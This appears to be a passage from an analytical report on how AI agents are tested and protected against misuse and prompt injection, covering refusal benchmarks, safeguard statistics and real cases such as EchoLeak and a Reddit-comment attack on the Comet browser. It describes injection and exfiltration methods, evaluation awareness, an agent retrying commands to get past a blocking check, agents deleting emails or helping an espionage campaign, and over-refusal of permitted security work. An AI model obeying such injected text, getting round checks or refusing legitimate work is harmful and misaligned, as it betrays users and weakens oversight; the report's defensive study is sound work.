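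GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing evaluations. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as this continues. In a prompt injection test, a model might resist an odd instruction because the simulated inbox looks like a test. Its score would then overstate how well it resists the same instruction in a real inbox.

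## Tests of whether agents refuse harmful tasks from their own users

A model can do well on injection tests by following only its user, but that doesn't help when the user asks for something harmful. The model then has to judge whether the task is harmful, often from a short request and a few files.

AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks from their own users. It gives the agent simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. It scores how much of each task the agent completes as well as whether it refuses. Several leading models of the time complied with many of the tasks without any jailbreak. A simple jailbreak template got others to comply too, and the scores showed that they could still do the work competently.

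### Two tests of Claude

Anthropic runs its first misuse test in Claude Code, its coding agent, with the usual tools and system prompt. The test includes 61 prohibited requests, such as writing malware or code to knock a website offline with a flood of traffic, and building software to monitor someone without their consent. It also includes 61 permitted requests, such as scanning a network, testing a website for vulnerabilities, and analyzing the results of a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a system). Anthropic runs each request ten times, for 1,220 runs in all.

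The second test lets the model control a sandboxed computer through the screen and the command line. Its 112 harmful tasks cover surveillance and unauthorized data collection, making and distributing harmful content, and abuse at scale. Unlike the Claude Code test, it has no permitted tasks to check whether the model refuses requests it should accept.

Anthropic runs both tests without the extra safeguards that its products may have. The table gives results from three system cards published in 2026. In the Claude Code columns, the first number is the percentage of prohibited requests the model refused, and the second is the percentage of permitted requests it helped with. The computer-use column gives the percentage of harmful tasks the model refused. Each model's computer-use percentage was the same in every card that included that model.

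| Model | Claude Code, June | Claude Code, July | Claude Code, September | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60 / 97.33 | – | – | 84.82 |
| Mythos Preview | 96.21 / 89.16 | – | – | 93.75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24 / 94.84 | 89.42 / 99.82 | – | 81.70 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25 / 99.64 | 90.25 / 99.64 | 90.7 / 99.0 | 85.71 |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37 / 91.55 | 92.37 / 91.55 | 90.7 / 96.9 | 84.68 |
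| Opus 5 | – | 89.00 / 99.82 | 83.6 / 99.7 | 93.75 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3 / 98.4 | 85.71 |

Claude Opus 5.5 followed later in September. Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

### Refusing more and helping less

In the July results, Sonnet 5 refused the highest share of prohibited requests (92.37%) and helped with the lowest share of permitted ones (91.55%). Opus 5 refused 89.00% of prohibited requests and helped with 99.82% of permitted ones. Per thousand requests of each kind, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 34 more prohibited requests than Opus 5 and about 83 more permitted ones.

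Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many real requests are harmful, which the test can't show because it has equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests. Suppose that one security request in a thousand is malicious. Out of a million requests, Sonnet 5 would stop about 34 more harmful ones than Opus 5, but it would also refuse more than 82,000 additional legitimate ones. The real number of additional refusals would be lower, since most ordinary requests look less suspicious than the ones in the test. The benefit could also be larger than the count suggests, because one successful piece of malware can do far more damage than one unhelpful answer.

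A developer can raise the refusal rate by making the model more cautious about everything, which also makes it less helpful with permitted requests, or by making it better at telling prohibited requests from permitted ones. The change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 looks more like the first, since refusals of prohibited requests rose by almost 16 points and help with permitted ones fell by almost 6. Mythos Preview went further in the same direction, refusing 96.21% of the prohibited requests but helping with only 89.16% of the permitted ones.

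But a model can refuse more prohibited requests without becoming less useful. In the June test, Mythos 5 helped with nearly every permitted request and refused about 90% of the prohibited ones, doing better than Sonnet 4.6 on both.

### The same model on a revised test

Opus 5 refused 89.0% of prohibited requests in the July card and 83.6% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such changes in earlier models' results to "evaluation updates" but does not say what it changed. The 5.4-point drop is larger than the 3.4-point gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among the four models in the July table. Those models differed more in how often they helped with permitted requests, by up to 8.3 points.

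Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If the score included all 610 runs on prohibited requests and their outcomes were independent, retesting an unchanged model should change the score by more than about 4 points only one time in twenty. Scores on a fixed set of prompts vary even less, because a model gives the same answer to many of them every time.

Opus 4.8's scores had changed in a similar way between June and July. Its refusal rate of harmful requests fell from 95.24% to 89.42%, while its help with permitted requests rose from 94.84% to 99.82%. The average of the two scores barely changed, so the revised test made Opus 4.8 look more permissive but about equally good at telling the two kinds of request apart. A new system prompt for Claude Code or a change in how the test grades partial help could have this effect.

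Anthropic concluded in July that Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 on both halves of the test, using a newer score for Opus 4.8. That was the right comparison if both models took the same version of the test. But Opus 5's refusal rate was about six points below the June score for Opus 4.8, so a reader who compared the two cards would have seen a decline that may not exist.

The July table may itself combine results from two versions of the test. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 have the same scores in June and July to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if Anthropic had retested them. If Anthropic reused the June scores, the July comparison between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 partly reflects differences between the two versions.

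The September results support this suspicion. Neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 had changed since July, but Sonnet 5's help with permitted requests rose from 91.55% to 96.9%, about as much as Opus 4.8's had risen in July. Sonnet 5 still helped with fewer permitted requests than Opus 5, but the gap shrank from 8.3 points to 2.8, while its lead in refusing prohibited requests grew from 3.4 points to 7.1.

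A simple correction can't make the old and new scores comparable either, because the revisions affected the models differently. Between July and September, Opus 5's refusal rate fell by 5.4 points, while Mythos 5's rose by about half a point. Models can be compared fairly only on the same version of the test, so developers need to retest older models and state which version they used.

### How much a refusal rate can vary by chance

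Even on an unchanged test, a small set of tasks gives an imprecise result. Mythos 5 refused 85.71% of the harmful computer-use tasks, or 96 of 112. If those tasks are a random sample of the harmful tasks that people might request, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.857\times 0.143}{112}}\approx 0.065,$$

or about 6.5 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Sonnet 5's score of 84.68% is only one point lower, equivalent to about one task, so this test gives no reason to prefer either model.

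Opus 5 scored 93.75%, equivalent to 105 of the 112 tasks. Its 8.0-point lead over Mythos 5 barely exceeds the margin of error for the difference between two such scores, which is about 7.9 points. Its 12-point lead over Opus 4.8 is well outside that margin. Anthropic found that the improvement over Opus 4.8 came mainly on tasks that involved compiling information to target private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Opus 5 is therefore probably better than Opus 4.8 at refusing these tasks, but the result is weaker evidence of improvement on other kinds of harm.

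Every model attempts the same 112 tasks, so Anthropic could show more clearly whether Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 is due to chance by publishing the result for each task. The published percentages show only that Opus 5 refused nine more tasks than Mythos 5. If Opus 5 refused nine tasks that Mythos 5 carried out, and the reverse never happened, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. If instead Opus 5 refused 16 tasks that Mythos 5 carried out, and Mythos 5 refused seven that Opus 5 carried out, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

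The margin of error for the Claude Code test depends on how much information the ten runs of each request add. If all 610 runs on prohibited requests were independent, a score of 89% would have a margin of about 2.5 points. At the other extreme, if the model always refused 54 of the 61 requests and always complied with the other seven, repeating them would add no information. The useful sample would then be only 61 requests, and the margin would be nearly 8 points. Repeating the same prompts measures the model's behavior on those prompts more precisely, but testers need new prompts to learn whether the result applies to other requests.

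How often a model refuses also depends on the kind of harm. In September, Opus 5 had the best computer-use score in the table but the worst refusal rate in Claude Code. The Claude Code test covers cybersecurity, while many of the computer-use tasks target people directly. In a separate automated audit of model behavior, Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. A company that wants to prevent its agent from compiling profiles of private individuals might therefore choose Opus 5, while one worried about malware would have reason to choose another model.

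### What an agent could do if it did not refuse

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, but not how much harm it could do. Anthropic tests how much harm its models could do in political influence campaigns by using "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. The fully trained versions refuse these tasks.

The agent has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, with tools to create accounts, post and track the results. Its goal is to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate in one scenario, and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. The simulation bans accounts and limits how fast the agent can post. Each model makes eight attempts at the hardest level, and Anthropic reports the median score out of 32.

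| Model, helpful-only version | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real influence campaign. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a model that can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the model scored close to the maximum. Claude also simulated the people the model was trying to influence, so the test can't show whether the model would change real people's minds.

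Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 both refused 85.71% of the harmful computer-use tasks. If Mythos 5.1 is also better at the tasks it agrees to do, it can cause more harm at the same refusal rate. As its models become more capable, a developer would have to keep raising the refusal rate to hold the expected harm steady.

Revising the test also changed the models' ranking here. In June, Anthropic graded each campaign on 70 success criteria, and Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, with 73.3% to 67.1% in voter suppression and 55.1% to 46.8% in polarization. In the July version, which had a more realistic simulation and new scoring, Mythos 5 led in voter suppression and was only half a point behind in polarization.

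### Requests that are hard to judge

Many requests don't show whether the user means harm. Someone maintaining a network and someone preparing to attack it would scan it with the same command. Security professionals need this dual-use help every day, so Anthropic's test counts refusing it as a failure.

A developer can look for features that are more common in attackers' requests. With Opus 5, for example, Anthropic allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks them in compiled programs, where attackers do more of their searching. The rule makes sense because the owners of a program usually have its source code. It will still let some attackers through, since anyone can download the source code of open-source software, and block some defenders who need to examine a compiled program from a supplier.

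Users can also claim to have permission. A real penetration tester and a criminal can both write that a system's owner has approved the work, and the model usually has no way to check. But a model that ignored every such claim would be of little use to real testers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In election tests, Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful requests that users described as authorized red teaming, although the answers it reviewed gave no meaningful help.

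One solution is to check the customer before the conversation starts, so the model doesn't have to rely on an unverifiable claim in a prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programs through which organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in these fields than the publicly available Fable. An employee could still use the model for unapproved work, or someone could steal an account.

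A third difficulty is that a user can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Anthropic's tests of conversations about elections give some idea of how much harder this makes refusal. Opus 5 refused all 300 prohibited requests when each arrived in a single message. In another test, simulated users escalated gradually within each of 120 conversations, and Anthropic judged the model's behavior appropriate in 91% of them, with a margin of 4 points. The two tests used different requests and the model was not acting as an agent, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of escalation alone. But the results show that a model can refuse every prohibited request in a single-message test and still fail in longer conversations.

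In longer exchanges, a model can keep refusing a request and still give harmful help. In one conversation, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time, but Anthropic found that its explanations described how someone could build such a list. The model would have passed a test that only checked whether it had declined. It can also give partial help without causing harm. When a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, which would work just as well on real voters.

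OpenAI has trained its models since GPT-5 to give this kind of answer, which it calls a safe completion. During training, it scores the content of the answer and not only whether the model refused, so the model can explain a general principle and leave out operational details. This suits dual-use questions better than a choice between refusing and complying. An agent can also leave a dangerous step out of an explanation, but it may have no partial option when the task is to run a command on someone else's server, because it can't take the command back afterward.

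### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers in a real campaign had claimed to be authorized and split their work into smaller tasks. It had detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

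The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. They split the operation into small technical tasks, so Claude didn't see its overall purpose. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Some security researchers criticized the report for giving too little technical detail for others to verify it, so the estimate of Claude's share of the work rests on Anthropic's account.

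The Claude Code test might not catch this kind of misuse. It scores each request separately, and its permitted half includes scanning networks and testing websites for vulnerabilities, which an intruder also needs to do early in an attack. A model could score 100% on both halves and still help with a campaign made up of such requests. A better test would give the agent a long series of tasks from one user, with the harmful purpose gradually becoming clear, and record how far the agent got before it stopped. It would also need matching series from legitimate penetration testers, to show whether the agent had recognized the attack or had just become suspicious of security work.

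## What filters, action checks and user confirmation add to the model

Safeguards can inspect a web page before the model acts on it, check an action before it runs, or ask the user to confirm it. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, they cut the number of successful attacks from about 400 to one, but in other tests they were far less effective.

### Claude in Chrome, from preview to general release

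In August 2025, Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers try Claude as a Chrome extension. The company's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations, in a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one successful attack, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking after reading an email made to look like it came from the user's employer. The email asked for a mailbox cleanup and said no further confirmation was needed.

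With Anthropic's mitigations on, the attack success rate fell to 11.2%. The company had rewritten the system prompt to cover sensitive data, blocked Claude from high-risk categories of websites, such as financial services, and begun testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. Users could also choose which sites Claude could open, and were asked to confirm before it made a purchase, published anything or shared personal data. Anthropic ran the tests in an experimental autonomous mode that kept only some of these protections.

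By November 2025, Anthropic had improved its classifiers and was testing with a new automated attacker, which combined known techniques and made 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Anthropic warned that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

The original safeguards had halved the success rate in August, but they hardly helped against the November attacker. The November safeguards later had the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a harder test that used attacks from professional red-teamers. Attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the November probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions. That is a reduction of about a twentieth, compared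 with more than four-fifths in the earlier test.

Anthropic has improved its probes since then and added a second kind of safeguard, which checks what the agent is about to do.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode combines the probes with this check on actions. Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code and later brought the same mechanism to Chrome. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design.

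In the inbox case, a probe scans the five emails before they reach the model. If the fifth looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and keep to the user's request. The model still receives the email and can still follow the injected instructions. If it then writes a call to forward the user's messages, a separate classifier compares that call with what the user asked for and can block it.

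In Claude Code, this classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that an attacker's text can't reach the classifier directly, and removes Claude's own explanations so that a hijacked agent's justifications can't influence the classifier. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the user's passwords to a website. The classifier doesn't receive the file's text, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the upload. Without the tool results, however, it sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

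Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit them inside the user's project without a classifier check, since users can review and undo those edits. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. When it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

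### Large gains in the browser, smaller ones elsewhere

The table gives results from Anthropic's July 2026 tests, all with thinking on. Each cell shows the result without safeguards and then with them.

| Surface and model | Safeguards tested | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | Probes and action check | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | Probes and action check | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
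| Coding, Opus 4.8 | Probes only | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | Probes only | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | Probes only | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | Probes only | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | Probes only | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |

The browser runs used both the probes and the action check, while the coding and computer-use runs used only the probes, so the difference in results doesn't show that browsing is easier to protect. The action check may account for most of the browser improvement, but Anthropic did not publish a browser result with the current probes alone. That result would also have been useful to customers, because Claude Cowork always uses probes but does not always use auto mode.

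Probes gave little protection against a persistent attacker in computer use. They reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by more than a quarter, but an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario still succeeded in eight scenarios, compared with seven without probes. That increase is probably due to chance, as is the increase for Mythos 5 in coding. Anthropic had reported a similar weakness in February for Opus 4.6. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

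### What zero out of 129 allows

Attackers broke none of the 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in auto mode. That is a strong result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If a share $p$ of all such scenarios were breakable, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 of them would be $(1-p)^{129}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

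$$p=1-0.05^{1/129}\approx 2.3\%.$$

So up to about one scenario in 43 could be breakable within the ten attempts Anthropic allowed. The test's 1,290 total attempts don't justify a bound ten times lower, because attempts in the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. Opus 5's second score of zero, with thinking off, adds little for the same reason, since it comes from the same 129 scenarios.

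By a similar calculation, Opus 4.8's one broken scenario is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, so the test can't show which of the two models is safer in auto mode. Anthropic's report on the general release also gives a rate of 0.3% for Fable 5 with both layers on and zero for Mythos 5, although the two run on the same underlying model. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks by hand and found all were in low-severity scenarios.

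The 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic selected them, whereas a real attacker would look for the situation the safeguards handle worst. Anthropic also does not state whether auto mode was running when the red-teamers developed their attacks. If it wasn't, the zero result may be no more reliable than the near-zero scores of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that the zero result depended on auto mode, but 129 scenarios are not enough to support its headline.

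A zero success rate for attacks is also weak evidence that a safeguard helps if attacks rarely succeed without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts.

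The same test is more informative about Auto-review, a similar check in OpenAI's Codex, because the model it protected, GPT-5.6 Sol, was easier to attack. Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the current rate may differ.

Later that August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in Claude Code with Opus 5, and said it worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026).

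### When two layers multiply protection

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action check independently. If their failures really were independent, the protection would multiply. With two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. In general, though, the chance that both miss an attack is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{probe misses})\times P(\text{check misses, given that the probe missed}).$$

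If the check misses half of the attacks that got past the probe, 5% of all attacks get through instead of 1%. If it misses every attack that the probe missed, it adds no protection.

Hiding tool results from the classifier in Claude Code makes the probe and the classifier less likely to fail together, because text that gets past the probe can't directly mislead the classifier. The separation is weaker in the Chrome extension, where the automated check can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's safety guide for the extension. The check probably needs the screenshot, since a click is hard to judge without knowing what is being clicked, but the screenshot can also contain the attacker's text.

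The layers may also miss the same attacks for other reasons. Anthropic keeps a library of successful attacks and uses it to train new models and improve the safeguards. A type of attack missing from the library could therefore get past both the models and the safeguards. The probe also depends on the model, because its warning only helps if the model acts on it.

Attacks that resemble ordinary work are especially likely to get past both layers. OpenAI reports that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed social engineering, because detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, a user might ask an agent to answer a supplier's email and send whatever figures the supplier needs. If the email is from someone posing as the supplier and asks for confidential prices, it need not look like an injection, and sending the prices matches the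 user's request.

### OpenAI's check on outgoing links

OpenAI has a safeguard that doesn't have to recognize the attack. It targets one way of stealing data through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if an injection gets an agent to open an address containing the user's private details, the website's owner can read them in the site's logs. The agent doesn't have to send a message, and the user may see nothing, because loading an image or a link preview is enough.

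A list of trusted websites would not solve this. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could route the request through one of them. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and users would learn to click through the warnings.

Before an agent automatically loads a link, OpenAI checks whether that exact address was already public. It compares the address with an index built by a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can load it, because the address is unlikely to contain anything from this user's chat. If not, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The check works equally well however persuasive the injection was, because it doesn't depend on the text that led the agent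 to the address.

A page can pass the check and still mislead the agent or contain further injections, and the check does not cover data that leaves in an email. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for people who want stricter limits. It restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker, which addresses only one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta". According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Willison (2026), an injection can still reach the model and distort its answer.

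### Asking the user first

Some actions are legitimate only if the user wants them, and no filter can determine whether the user does. OpenAI therefore trains its agents to stop and ask before certain steps, such as a purchase. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in at least 99.9% of the most serious ones, which included payments and changes to who can open a document. OpenAI considered the 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent needed this protection because, in the visual browser, it resisted only 67% of injections that told it to find sensitive data and send it out.

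When the model decides whether to ask the user for confirmation, an injection can target that decision. The email in Anthropic's 2025 test did this by claiming that no confirmation was necessary. If the surrounding software enforces the pause, an injection can't prevent it by persuading the model not to ask. ChatGPT's agent had a pause of this kind, called Watch Mode, which stopped the agent on sensitive sites such as email or banking when the user looked away.

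OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions, on by default, that tells the agent when it needs approval. The tests used simulated office tasks involving email, web browsing, project management and sales. The table gives the percentage of unintended outcomes, first without the policy and then with it.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
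| All types | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol most with transactions, probably because a purchase is an obvious point at which to ask the user for confirmation. An agent that attaches the wrong file may not detect any reason to ask. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so the better model mattered more than the policy in these tasks. The policy improved Astra's overall result by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance, since OpenAI gives no sample size.

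OpenAI made the tasks behind these figures difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. An agent could cause harm with no attacker present, so the figures don't measure resistance to injection. There was also a safe way to complete each task.

### People who approve by habit

Confirmation protects users only if they read what they approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 figures. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate is not alarming in itself. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention when Claude asks less often and about larger decisions.

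Anthropic tested user confirmation with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced an ordinary request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

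The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers guarding a real database may do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

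The tester study also shows that a second layer can add little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only six of them. They would have caught about 16 if human and automated failures had been independent. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### False alarms, workarounds and computing costs

A stricter check blocks more legitimate work. To limit this, auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the first pass alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. At those rates, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked 17 times by the first pass alone and about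 once by the full process.

The second pass also cleared some actions the first had rightly flagged. The share of simulated data thefts that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. For real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code has not approved overwriting the code's history.

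After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic hardened it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The probes involve the same compromise between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with a version that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. With the new version, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of 389 test scenarios, up from one. Two older models also did slightly worse.

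A safeguard that misses a few more harmful actions but interrupts less often can make users safer, because people turn off safeguards that interrupt them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let the riskiest commands run without being checked by the classifier.

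Agents can also try to work around a block. OpenAI tested this by starting runs just after Auto-review had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

Each check also takes computing power. Anthropic saves some by running the slower pass only on flagged actions, and in August it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on most plans for the classifier's use. In Chrome, the classifier also reduces privacy, because Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot sent to it.

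## Attacks on products in use and how far test results carry over

The tests described so far mostly use simulated inboxes, websites and code. Researchers have also attacked assistants already in use, and at least one thief has stolen cryptocurrency through AI agents. Several of these attacks depended on parts of the product that tests often leave out, such as the code that displays the assistant's answers.

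### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and files. It can read anything the employee can, but it can't send email by itself. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could still steal data by emailing the employee. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

When an employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve an email from an outside attacker along with internal files. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with details from those files in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. The attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer did not refer to it.

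Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier scanned incoming text for injections, but it missed an email worded like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognize every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from elsewhere, and the researchers sent the data through that service. OpenAI's check on outgoing links would probably have stopped this last step, because an address containing newly stolen data would not already be in a public index.

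Three layers of defense give less protection than they seem to if an attacker can study them separately. Suppose each layer independently lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked an attempt would need about a million attempts to get past all three. An attacker who can tell, and can keep whatever already works, would need about 300.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details came out in June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, but Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Many of those attacks required the victim to click a link.

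A test that checks only for harmful tool calls would have missed EchoLeak, because Copilot didn't call a tool to send the data. It wrote an answer, and the software that displayed the answer sent the data.

### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

The assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, can read pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that a stranger could take control of the assistant through a comment on a web page. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes the demonstration.

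A user opens a Reddit post and asks an AI assistant to summarize it. One of the comments contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them. It finds the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requests a one-time login code, reads the code in the user's Gmail, and posts the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account.

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading data on another. That protection didn't help here, because the assistant moved between the sites using the user's own logins. It didn't need this access to summarize a Reddit post.

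Chaikin and Kaul Sahib blame Comet for passing text to its model without distinguishing the web page from the user's request. If they are right, a model trained to give web pages less authority than users could still have failed in Comet, because Comet didn't mark which text came from the page. A vendor's test of the same model in a different product would not have revealed this problem.

The flaw also proved hard to fix. Perplexity first tried to fix it two days after the report, and Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. By August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its findings a week later. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this type of attack.

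### GPT-Red and the office vending machine

Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs, runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. It talks with customers on Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. OpenAI had GPT-Red, its automated attacker, try to manipulate the live agent.

GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order. The attack OpenAI describes used invented details to make a message look like it came from a trusted administrator.

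Because customers are the agent's users, this was closest to a direct prompt injection, with the business as the victim. Software could prevent it by checking the sender's account before allowing a price change, no matter how convincing the message was. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the results in July 2026.

This case shows that an attack that succeeds in a simulation can also succeed against a live product. But if GPT-Red had found nothing in the simulation, the real agent could still have had a weakness that the simulation lacked. It is also a single case, and few outsiders could build such a close copy of a company's private agent, though they can practice on a public product using their own accounts.

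### Two cryptocurrency thefts

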